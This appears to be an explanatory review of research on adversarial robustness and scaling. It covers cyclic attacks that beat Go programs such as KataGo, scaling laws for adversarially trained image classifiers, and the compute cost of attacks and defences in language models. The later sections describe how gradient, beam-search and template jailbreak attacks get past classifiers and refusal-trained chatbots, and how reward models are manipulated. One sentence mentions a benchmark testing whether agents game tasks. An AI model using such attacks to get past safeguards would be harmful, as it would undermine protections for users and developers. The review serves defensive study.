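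Search may protect a program better when the program has also had defence training. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the new cyclic adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network by 38 percentage points. For the undefended 2022 network, going from 4,096 to 10 million visits cut the original adversary's win rate by only 25 points. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the original adversary had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, and the new one against no more than about 1,000. The new one may simply have been less prepared for deep search.

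The nine rounds also made KataGo somewhat weaker. At 4,096 visits, the final version was about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network it came from and lost 66% of its games against that network, though it was still far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues had accepted this loss of strength in advance by using many more games against adversaries than KataGo's developer does.

### A different kind of network

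The programs with this weakness almost certainly all used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Golaxy and FineArt are closed, so outsiders can only assume that they did. David Wu suggested that convolutional networks learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large groups. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly, so it might not have this weakness.

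Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play. It was slower to train than a convolutional network and weaker for the same amount of computation. Even so, it played at roughly the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and won two of three games against professionals with 65,536.

The cyclic attack also worked against the transformer. The original adversary, trained only against convolutional networks, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand and found this the easiest of the attacks to carry out.

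The extra training for this adversary took 409 GPU-days, nearly three-quarters of the 563 used to train the transformer it attacked. That transformer had only a small fraction of KataGo's training, so the test gives little indication of how much compute an attack on a fully trained transformer would need. It is still strong evidence that convolution isn't the cause of the weakness.

The transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board, where a ring covers less distance. It should have done better there if the problem was that 16 layers were too few to take in the whole board. In one 11-by-11 position that Black was winning, it gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits. When Tseng and colleagues changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate for White fell below 2%. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the mistake. They also mention another group's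 network that combines convolution with a transformer. It still misjudges some cyclic positions, but less often than a convolutional network of similar size.

Of the features these programs share, that leaves self-play as the most likely cause of their vulnerability, though Tseng and colleagues didn't test it directly. They suggest possible alternatives to self-play, either training against a varied population of opponents or using the methods behind strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego.

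### Network size on its own

These experiments varied playing strength, search, defence training and network type. None trained new adversaries against networks that differed only in size, so they can't show whether a larger Go network is harder to attack.

Wang and colleagues followed three kinds of KataGo network through the first months of training on cyclic positions: one with 40 blocks of layers, one with 60 wider blocks, and one with 18 blocks of a newer design. All three learned from the same pool of games, and for a given amount of data they improved at about the same rate against the original adversary. This suggests that a bigger network doesn't learn to defend against a known attack much faster, at least in this size range. But the networks differed in more than size. The adversary was also fixed, and developing a new attack might have taken much more effort against some networks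 than others.

KataGo's successive versions can't substitute for such a test because they differ in design as well as size. The May 2024 network has about 26 million parameters, fewer than the 2022 network's 47 million, but its better design makes it play better for the same amount of computation. Tseng and colleagues enlarged their transformer during training, from 4 layers to 8 and then 16, but each enlargement came with more training. The transformer's vulnerability to the original adversary dropped each time they switched to a new, larger network, which started from random values, and then quickly returned as that network learned to play.

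They also trained a convolutional network of fixed size, so that only the amount of training changed. Both this network and the transformer lost more often to the original adversary as they grew stronger, which counts against the expectation that robustness comes with strength. Part of the effect may arise because this adversary learned its strategy against strong opponents. Wang and colleagues noticed that a very early version of KataGo often made unnecessary defensive moves, much as a human beginner does, and that some of these saved the ring by accident.

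KataGo began releasing larger, 28-block networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left them out because their modified version of KataGo couldn't run them without more engineering work. To test the effect of size directly, researchers would need to train networks of several sizes on the same games, give them all the same defence training, and then use the same amount of compute to train a new adversary against each.

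### KataGo in 2026

KataGo released version 1.16.5 in May 2026, when volunteers were still donating computing time to its public training run. The project has also released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that the strongest of them gives significantly better analysis for the same amount of search and misreads fewer complicated fights. The older design is still in use. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents game their assigned tasks, uses KataGo 1.18.2 as an opponent, with an 18-block network of the same type that Tseng and colleagues attacked.

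The new transformers could settle whether the one that Tseng and colleagues built was simply too small or too briefly trained. They may also have learned from David Wu's cyclic positions, since in 2023 all the networks in KataGo's main run trained on a common pool of games. Better play in ordinary fights isn't enough to show that they are safe from the attack, because KataGo remained vulnerable to a newly trained adversary after every earlier gain in strength.

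## Image classifiers: what adversarial training at larger scale achieves

The Go experiments never varied network size on its own, but researchers have trained hundreds of image classifiers of different sizes on different amounts of data and attacked them all in the same way. They have also fitted formulas to the results to estimate how much more robustness further scaling could bring.

### Robust accuracy

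Most of this research uses two labelled image datasets. CIFAR-10 has photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The limit ε on the change to each colour value is usually 8/255 of the brightness range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after the worst change within the limit ε.

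Nobody can try every possible change, so in practice "worst" means the worst that known attacks can find. The usual test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under it. AutoAttack computes new changes for each model but uses the same method against every defence, so an attack tailored to a particular defence could still lower a model's score.

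Images that a model misclassifies without any attack also lower its robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.3% of attacked ones. It therefore gets about 25% of attacked images wrong, but the attack succeeds on only about 20% of the images that the model had classified correctly.

### The two loops of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

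min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label and δ the attacker's change to the picture. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. The loss L rises as the model's answer f_θ(x + δ) gets worse. The attacker picks δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer picks the model's parameters θ to make that worst loss as small as possible.

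Training approximates this with two nested loops. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) start the inner loop with a small random change to the picture. They then repeat three steps ten times: compute how the loss responds to each colour value, move every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and pull back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to lower the loss, partly on the altered picture and partly on the original. The inner loop then starts again, because the old alterations were computed for the previous weights.

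An ordinary training step takes about as much compute as running the network forward three times. For an adversarial training step with ten attack steps, Bartoldson and colleagues count the equivalent of 27 forward runs, or nine times as much compute.

Training against too weak an attack can also limit the robustness of a large network. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reports that the largest of three networks was less robust than the medium one until it was trained against a two-step attack. Scaling up adversarial training may therefore require more attack steps per image as well as a bigger network and more images.

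### What ordinary training at scale does

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures without adversarial training, labels 76.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) attacked it on a random sample of 1,000 pictures with ε = 4/255, and its robust accuracy was 0%.

Scale does help against changes that nobody has optimised to fool the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They shifted colours, laid patterns of geometric shapes over the pictures, and used blurred photographs and artistic renderings. With ten times as many parameters, the attack success rate was about 13 percentage points lower on average. With ten times as much data, it was about 3 points lower, but most of that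 difference came from larger models having larger datasets, and the data itself accounted for less than half a point.

Data quality seemed to matter more than quantity. The most robust model, the largest version of DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected pictures and failed on only 10.3% of the pictures it had previously labelled correctly. Models trained on about 155 times as many pictures from the web were almost as robust.

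A larger ordinary model is therefore better at recognising a fox behind a grid of coloured shapes, but an attacker with access to its gradient can still make it fail on almost every picture. Resistance to such attacks comes from adversarial training, and most research on scale examines how much more resistance larger networks and datasets can provide.

### Early gains from larger networks and more data

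*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% in 2018 to 71% in 2023. Industrial laboratories with big budgets trained many of the best models, which were very large. Researchers made the networks deeper and wider, mostly using a design called WideResNet. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number gives the depth and the second the width.

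Researchers also looked for more data, because CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Work published in 2019 showed that adding unlabelled images significantly improved robustness. Later groups used generative models to make new images in the style of CIFAR-10, eventually as many as 50 million. By 2023 it was clear that larger models and more data both helped, but it was unclear how long the gains would continue.

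### A first scaling law, and a very flat one

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, which took more than 10,000 GPU-hours. The networks had between 36 million and 266 million parameters. The researchers also varied the loss function, the number of attack steps in training (from 1 to 10) and the length of training, and gave some networks a million synthetic pictures. They then divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the most robust network in each, and fitted

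robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × compute^0.01

With an exponent of 0.01, doubling the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.007, which would lift a model from 60% to about 60.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much compute, but the real figure could be very different because the published exponent has only one significant digit. Carbon emissions grew almost in proportion to compute. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute was neither an effective nor an efficient way to make models robust.

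Their own data suggest that the law describes only how accuracy improves with compute when networks have at most a million extra pictures, and that it is of little use for predicting the effect of adding data as well. Accuracy rose considerably faster with compute in the networks that had synthetic pictures. The best of the 320 networks reached 60.1%, whereas other researchers had already reached about 71% with up to 50 million synthetic pictures.

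One of their set-ups copied a published recipe that was supposed to give 63.6%, but they got 59.9% despite carefully checking the code and settings. Differences between training recipes can evidently affect results as much as a very large increase in compute.

### A law with separate terms for size, data and data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues varied the data much more. They trained WideResNets mostly on synthetic images, in 238 runs that used over 10^22 operations in total. They fitted their scaling laws using eight model sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, and between 5 million and 100 million images. The images came from seven generators, which they rated by FID, a measure of how far a set of synthetic images departs from real ones. FID ranged from 35.5 for the worst generator to 1.65 for the best.

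Their second and most convenient formula predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N, the number of training pictures D and the FID:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse pictures raise E and lower B, so they leave more loss that scaling can't remove and make each extra picture less useful. A straight line fitted to the same experiments then converts loss into robust accuracy:

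robust accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

The law also implies that, as training compute increases, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate if the pictures are good. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large for the amount of data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more pictures beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million parameters, by about one point.

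### Working through an extrapolation

The most robust model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained had 366 million parameters and saw 500 million images. At an FID of 1.65, B is 7.53 and E is 0.561. The size term is 6.69/113.6 = 0.059 and the data term is 7.53/100.2 = 0.075. Adding both to E gives a total loss of 0.695, for which the straight line predicts a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

The model was not among the runs used to fit the formula, but its measured accuracy under AutoAttack, 73.71%, was close to the formula's prediction. The match is partly luck, because the formula predicts accuracy under a slightly weaker attack that usually gives scores about one point higher.

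Training compute is about 7,822 × N × D operations. Multiplying both the network and the dataset by ten therefore takes 100 times as much compute, and the formula gives these results:

| Parameters | Pictures seen | Training compute | Predicted robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 500 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 73.7% |
| 3.66 billion | 5 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 77.8% |
| 36.6 billion | 50 billion | 1.4 × 10^25 | 80.3% |
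| No limit | No limit | No limit | 83.7% |

The first hundredfold increase adds about 4 points and the second about 2.5. With these generators, even unlimited compute would not reach 84%. Perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero) would lower E to 0.48 and raise the ceiling to about 90%, the limit that Bartoldson and colleagues report.

They estimate that reaching human level, also about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect data. The best 2024 graphics processors, 25,000 of them running together, would need about 3,000 years to do that. By their formula, the best use of that much computation would be to train a network of roughly 3 trillion parameters on 45 trillion tiny pictures, each belonging to one of ten classes.

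The rate of improvement is better supported than the ceiling. The largest run used about 10^21 operations, so the human-level estimate extrapolates the curve to hundreds of millions of times more compute. It also assumes that the linear relationship between loss and accuracy still holds at losses nobody has reached. Another formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to the same experiments has a minimum loss of 0.52, which would put the ceiling nearer 87%.

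### Do attacked pictures still show the same thing?

A ceiling of 90% could mean that adversarial training has a basic flaw, or that some attacked pictures no longer have a right answer. To find out whether changes within ε keep the label the same, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to label the 2,629 test pictures, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had succeeded against their best model.

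On average, the people got about 64% of the attacked pictures right, and they did about 25 percentage points better on the unaltered versions. Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people who judged it, or one who was confident, gave the original label. By that rule 727 pictures were invalid, and some of these no longer showed anything recognisable. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for example seeing a dog where the original showed a horse.

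If people got all the other 7,371 pictures right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling. With the invalid pictures removed, the model scores 79.5% and people would score about 96.5%. The invalid pictures therefore account for part of the gap between the model and a perfect score, but the model is still 17 points below people without them.

The study was small, and all three participants belonged to the research team. The attack was aimed at the model, and nobody searched for the pictures that would fool people most, so the human figure isn't a robust accuracy in the usual sense. People also mislabelled around a tenth of the unaltered versions, so roughly 3 of the 10 points they lost weren't due to the attack. The close agreement between the human figure and the scaling law suggests that both reflect the same limit, but doesn't establish it.

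### Why robustness takes so much data

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) looked at data and compute separately. They used networks whose output can't change by more than the input does, so a short calculation proves that no small change to the input can alter a confident answer. The share of pictures with a correct and proven answer is called certified robust accuracy. Unlike a score under AutoAttack, it can't be lowered by a better attack.

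They trained these networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, and gave smaller subsets proportionally more passes so that compute stayed the same. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified robust accuracy. More compute with the same data helped much less, and the gains flattened out. The networks learned to classify the training pictures robustly but failed on new ones, which suggests that they had enough capacity but too few training examples.

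Prach and Lampert also proved that even when a perfectly robust classifier exists, learning it can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of features. In their example, each item has many large features and one tiny feature. The tiny feature always reveals the label, so an ordinary learner can rely on it and never make a mistake. An attacker can erase it with a very small change. The large features also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary rule that a learner has to memorise one combination at a time. Twenty such features, each taking one of two values, have about a million combinations, and each further feature doubles the number.

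Real pictures are less extreme than the example, but they also contain faint patterns that help a model classify them. When Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most, only about 2% of the variation was left. An ordinary network trained on the remainder still got about 85% of test pictures right. A robust model has to ignore these faint patterns because an attacker can overwrite them. Ordinary training can make a model very accurate by using them, which gives the decoupling view a concrete mechanism.

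### The best results now

The RobustBench record on CIFAR-10 has moved little since 2024. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) listed the leader at 75.28%, and the newest model in the ranking dated from 2024. The leader has the same WideResNet-94-16 design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, with an adjustment called MeanSparse applied after training. It leads that model by about 1.6 points. By the scaling law, getting the same gain from size and data would have taken about four times the compute.

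In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) noted that adversarial training had mostly used small networks and tiny images while the rest of the field moved to web-scale data. To test a much larger scale on ImageNet, they trained a large vision transformer on about a billion web images, doing most of the training at low resolution to reduce compute. Their model beat the previous record by 11.4 points. The released model gets 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy, compared with 62.12% robust accuracy for the RobustBench leader.

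In 2025 Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start. It processed more than 5 billion training samples, which took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU v4 chips. Without special training on ImageNet's labels, it reached 60.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with zero for OpenAI's CLIP. Earlier groups had instead briefly trained a finished CLIP on attacked ImageNet pictures. The best of their models reached 42.5%, and these models lost much of their accuracy on other kinds of picture. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also argues for web data over labelled classes, but uses it to adapt an existing CLIP.

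| Model | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best model, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| RobustBench leader, July 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ordinary training | ImageNet | 76.6% | 0% |
| ΔCLIP, 2025 | ImageNet | 74.8% | 60.0% |
| RobustBench leader, July 2026 | ImageNet | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues' transformer, 2024 | ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |

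No result has exceeded the predicted CIFAR-10 ceiling, but the best score is still 8 points below the limit for existing generators, and testing that limit would take far more compute than any of these researchers used. The ImageNet results don't contradict the ceiling, because they use an ε half as large and bigger images. They do suggest that the first scaling law was too pessimistic, since adversarial training had a lot of room to improve with web-scale data.

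### The price in accuracy

Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than models trained in the ordinary way. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found them, on average, 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.9% on clean images, while the best ordinary model gets 91.0%.

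The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has been shrinking. The average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Wang, Xie and colleagues say that their method reduces clean performance little or not at all, and ΔCLIP is within two points of OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet. But ΔCLIP is a larger network trained on different images, so the same network might have scored higher with ordinary training. On satellite photographs, ΔCLIP is right 37.8% of the time, compared with about 61% for OpenAI's model, and its accuracy drops to 5% under attack.

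### Robust to what?

A model can withstand changes of one size and often fail on slightly larger ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues used ΔCLIP as the image encoder for LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, and adversarially trained LLaVA as well. The version trained on changes of up to 4/255 answered 73.8% of questions correctly on clean pictures, 64.9% under attacks of that size, and 43.9% at 8/255. A version trained at 8/255 did better against the larger changes (52.4%) but worse on clean pictures (69.5%). Developers therefore have to choose which attack strength to train for, since training for a stronger attack lowered accuracy on weaker attacks and clean pictures.

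The type of limit also matters. The transformer that gets 71.0% when the limit applies to each colour value gets 46.7% when the limit applies to the sum of all changes. The two limits allow different amounts of damage, so the drop alone doesn't show that the transformer's defence is narrow. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that small adjustments to network design and training improved robustness even to types of image change that the models hadn't trained on.

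Zimmerli and colleagues tested more directly whether protection carries over to new patterns. They trained an older network, ResNet50, on pictures covered with coloured geometric patterns. It learned to recognise pictures covered by patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, and came close to human performance on one of them. The protection failed when the patterns had new colours. This resembles the result in Go, where training on known rings stopped those rings but not a larger one.

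These results are only partly comparable with those from Go, because an image attacker has to stay within ε. If no change within that limit makes the model misclassify a picture, extra attack compute doesn't help. The experiments therefore measure how many pictures are safe from attacks using a roughly fixed amount of compute, and don't give an offence–defence slope. More defence compute and data can protect more pictures against a precisely specified attacker, but the gains shrink with each step. An attacker who can choose a different kind of change may not need any more compute.

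## Language models: model size, attack compute and adversarial training

Most tests on image classifiers fix the attacker's effort and count how many images the model still classifies correctly. In their experiments on language models, Howe and colleagues varied both the attacker's and the defender's compute, so their results show how much more compute an attacker needs as a model grows or undergoes more adversarial training. They used Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion.

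### Turning language models into classifiers

For each of six tasks, Howe and colleagues replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained each model on 20,000 examples. The models learned to classify whether an email is spam (Spam), whether a film review is positive (IMDB), whether two strings are the same (PasswordMatch) and which of two words is longer (WordLength). In the other two tasks, the model reads two conversations with an AI assistant and picks the one in which the assistant was more helpful (Helpful) or less harmful (Harmless). For a seventh task, StrongREJECT, the researchers left the Qwen2.5 models as chatbots and tested whether the models refused harmful requests.

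A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, whereas another language model, GPT-4o, had to grade the replies on StrongREJECT. Small models can also classify well, and even the smallest Pythia model got at least 98% of emails right. On StrongREJECT, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 56% of the harmful requests before any attack, and only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90%. If a model rarely refuses to begin with, an attack can't reduce its refusals much, so a refusal test can't fairly compare models whose sizes differ a thousandfold.

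The results apply most directly to classifiers, such as the filters that screen a chatbot's answers for harmful content. Howe and colleagues expect the results to be relevant to chatbots too, but leave most tests of this to later work.

All three of their attacks add a short string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the end of the text. The random attack tries random strings. The gradient attack searches for a string that causes an error by using the model's gradients, which requires access to its weights. The beam-search attack searches for such a string without the weights. The right answer stays the same because, for example, a few odd words after an email don't change whether it is spam. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on samples from the tasks where the design didn't guarantee it.

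### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, the gradient attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On Spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on WordLength. The pattern was similar but weaker for the other two attacks.

Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones seemed more robust on Harmless but not on Spam. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because larger models wrote much of the text that Qwen2.5 was trained on. Small models may have picked up some of the larger ones' robustness from that text, enough for an easy task like Spam but not for a hard one like Harmless.

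On StrongREJECT, the test closest to a jailbreak, every increase in size made the model harder to attack. But this test gives the weakest evidence about the effect of size alone, because these chatbots had gone through safety training. Howe and colleagues think that training probably explains the steady trend, since classifiers showed a similar one after a few rounds of adversarial training.

Some of the irregularity is due to chance. Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an early report on the same project, that each Pythia size was pretrained only once. To estimate how much chance matters, they took copies of each model saved during the last 3% of pretraining and turned each copy into a classifier. The copies of each model were almost identical, yet some were much easier to attack than others. This variation could outweigh the effect of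 doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase.

Their explanation is that training can end in many different solutions that work equally well on ordinary text. Only some of these also withstand attack, and ordinary training doesn't favour them. A comparison between two neighbouring sizes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size. The improvement on IMDB is harder to attribute to chance, because it spans a 1,500-fold range of model sizes.

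Even where size helps, it takes a large increase to gain much robustness. In the October 2024 talk, Gleave said that the attack success rate on Spam fell from about 90% to 10% over three orders of magnitude in model size, and called this quite inefficient.

### What more attack compute buys

Results were much more regular on the attacker's side. For every model, the attack success rate rose smoothly with attack compute, roughly according to

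p / (1 − p) = k·C^a

where p is the success rate, C is the attack compute, and k and a are constants for a given model, task and attack. The left-hand side is the odds of success. If a were 0.5, an attacker who used four times as much compute would double the odds. That would raise a success rate of 1% to about 2%, or a success rate of 50% to about 67%.

A defender wants both k and a to be small. Larger models usually started out harder to attack, and a was often smaller too, so extra compute helped the attacker less. For the gradient attack on Pythia, a generally fell with model size on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, but hardly changed on the two simpler tasks, PasswordMatch and WordLength. In some cases, though, extra compute helped the attacker more against larger models, as with the random attack on WordLength and the beam-search attack on Spam.

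Larger Pythia models also took more attack steps to break. The Qwen2.5 models took about the same number of steps at every size, so attacking the larger ones used more compute mainly because each step required more compute.

### Adversarial training

The smallest Pythia models went through 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest through 5, to keep total compute roughly similar. After the first few rounds, four-fifths of the training examples in each round were attacked ones, chosen to favour recent attacks and those the model handled worst. Pythia models trained against the gradient attack were at least as accurate on ordinary text as before. Image classifiers usually lose some accuracy in adversarial training, but the Pythia models' tasks are simpler and the attacks only add text at the end.

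With adversarial training, robustness improved much more consistently with model size, and larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 1 billion parameters. On IMDB, attacks on the larger models succeeded less than 50% of the time after three rounds of training and less than 20% after ten. The success rate against the smaller models levelled off at around 50%.

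But each example takes more compute to find and train on when the model is larger, and this outweighed the benefit of needing fewer examples. A developer who can generate attacks automatically may therefore get more robustness per unit of compute from a small model. If people have to write the attacks by hand, examples are scarce, and a large model gains more robustness from each one.

For either kind of developer, adversarial training is a far more efficient use of compute than making the model bigger. Howe and colleagues compared Pythia models after adversarial training that used 0.5% as much compute as pretraining. All of them were harder to attack than before, and the larger models were still harder to attack than the smaller ones. On the Spam task, the training also reduced how much an attacker gained from each increase in attack compute.

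### Protection against attacks that weren't in the training

A developer can't know in advance which attack a model will face. Howe and colleagues first strengthened the gradient attack by running it for 128 steps, though the models had trained against at most 64. Models of every size resisted it better than they had before adversarial training. Training against the gradient attack also protected every size against the beam-search attack, and this protection was still improving when training ended.

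Training against the random attack, by contrast, gave little protection against the gradient attack. Across two tasks, that attack's success rate fell below 50% for only one model. Howe and colleagues can't tell whether this is because the random attack works differently or because it is much weaker.

They also changed the position of the adversarial text. All the training attacks had put it at the end of the prompt, so a model could have learned to ignore the last few tokens. When the text was nine-tenths of the way through the prompt, larger models became steadily more robust during training. Some small ones stopped improving, and the smallest got worse on IMDB. The size needed seems to depend on the task. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters coped with the new position on Spam but not on Harmless. The training didn't protect models of any size when the text was at the start of the prompt.

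All these attacks add gibberish, so they are still quite alike. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares attacks that differ more. One of its targets is a reward model with 3 billion parameters. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train other models. Three of the attacks edit a bad answer until it outscores a good one. The first makes random typos and word changes, the second makes swaps guided by the gradient, and the third makes swaps that another language model rates as plausible. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

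The table shows how often each attack succeeded after different kinds of adversarial training. Combined training uses the other three kinds, plus small changes to the numbers that represent each token inside the model.

| Trained against | Typos and word changes | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typos and word changes | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
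| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Combined training | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Only training on inserted sentences came close to stopping that attack. It also helped a little against the other attacks, though not for every type of model. Tamber and colleagues also tested rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. Training a reranker against inserted sentences made gradient-guided swaps succeed slightly more often and in fewer steps. Training it against typos made inserted sentences succeed slightly more often.

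The success rates are high partly because the attack budget was generous, at up to 512 steps with 256 candidate texts per step. Plausible swaps still beat the combined reward model 97% of the time, but took 83 steps on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues warn that a smaller budget can make a defence look much better than it is.

Safety training can make a model weaker against one attack while strengthening it against others. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training, allowing each attack ten steps. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 98% of the time against the original and 75% against the further-trained model. The gradient attack's success rate rose from 36% to 67%.

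### The offence–defence slope

For each Pythia model, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2% success rate on the Spam task against the compute used for adversarial training. A spammer who put that much attack compute into each email would get about one in 50 past the filter. The slope was below 1 for every model, which favours the attacker.

Larger models learned more from their first round of adversarial training, and breaking them took more compute, even as a share of pretraining compute. The researchers think this trend could eventually give defenders the advantage.

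The slope doesn't seem to improve with model size. In another version of the analysis, with a success rate of 5%, the slope on IMDB was below 1 and size had little effect on it. On Spam, it was about 1 for the smaller models and possibly lower for the larger ones. Any improvement for the defender would therefore have to come from c in the formula A = c·D^b.

How fast c must grow for attack compute to rise as quickly as defence compute depends on b. If developers always use the same share of pretraining compute for adversarial training, a model with 100 times the pretraining compute gets 100 times the defence compute. With b at 0.5 and c unchanged, the attack then needs only ten times as much compute, so c would have to be ten times higher to match the increase in defence compute. In general, attack compute grows faster than defence compute only if c grows faster than pretraining compute raised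 to the power 1 − b.

Some of that growth happens automatically, because the compute for each attack step on a Pythia model rises in proportion to its pretraining compute. If the two models in the example took the same number of attack steps to break, the attacker would need 100 times as much compute for the larger one, which only matches the increase in pretraining compute. For the defender's position to improve, the larger model must also take more steps to break after the same relative amount of adversarial training, as the larger Pythia models generally did.

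The defender can win in the long run only if this continues in models far larger than 11.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues didn't have enough compute to test even the largest Qwen2.5 model, which has 72 billion. Developers would also have to keep increasing defence compute along with pretraining compute. They couldn't get the same result by increasing defence compute alone on a model of fixed size, because the slope is below 1.

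The trend also has to hold for the attacks people actually use. The slopes come from the gradient attack, which the models had also trained against. An attack that needs less compute would lower the line and might also change its slope.

Howe and colleagues don't estimate when, if ever, attack and defence would cost the same. That would require absolute costs, which they didn't measure. Making an attack 100 times as expensive could mean raising its cost from one cent to one dollar, or from $10,000 to $1 million. An attack also stops being worthwhile once it costs more than training a model without safeguards.

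### How the conclusions changed

The first report, in July 2024, covered only four tasks and two attacks, and didn't compare the attacker's compute with the defender's. By October, Gleave could say that doubling the compute for adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed, a slope of 1. The defender still used orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker, and Gleave didn't think that larger models changed the balance much.

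The final paper reports a less favourable slope than the talk did, but a more favourable effect of model size. Part of the difference may come from which results the researchers emphasised, since the talk's slope of 1 matches the slope for the smaller models on Spam at a 5% success rate.

In 2024, Howe and colleagues reported that training against the random attack protected larger models against the gradient attack but didn't protect smaller ones. They suggested that only the larger models had learned a general strategy, such as ignoring strange text at the end of the input. The final paper instead found that this protection was weak at every size and slightly greater for small models. The 2024 test ran the gradient attack for only 10 steps, while the later test ran it for up to 128. The protection in larger models may have been real but too weak to withstand a longer attack.

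### Other tests of size

According to Howe and colleagues, Ganguli and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models resisted human red-teamers somewhat better, but the correlation was weak and the study covered only three sizes. Howe and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Anil and colleagues of an attack that fills the prompt with a large number of examples. The attack worked better on larger models that could read longer prompts.

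The effect of size depends heavily on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three Qwen2.5 chatbots with 200 harmful requests. They used the gradient attack, the rewriting attack and a template attack, which puts the request into one of several well-known jailbreak formats. The table shows how many trillion operations each attack took to reach a 50% success rate, with its success rate after ten steps in brackets.

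| Model size | Template attack | Rewriting attack | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
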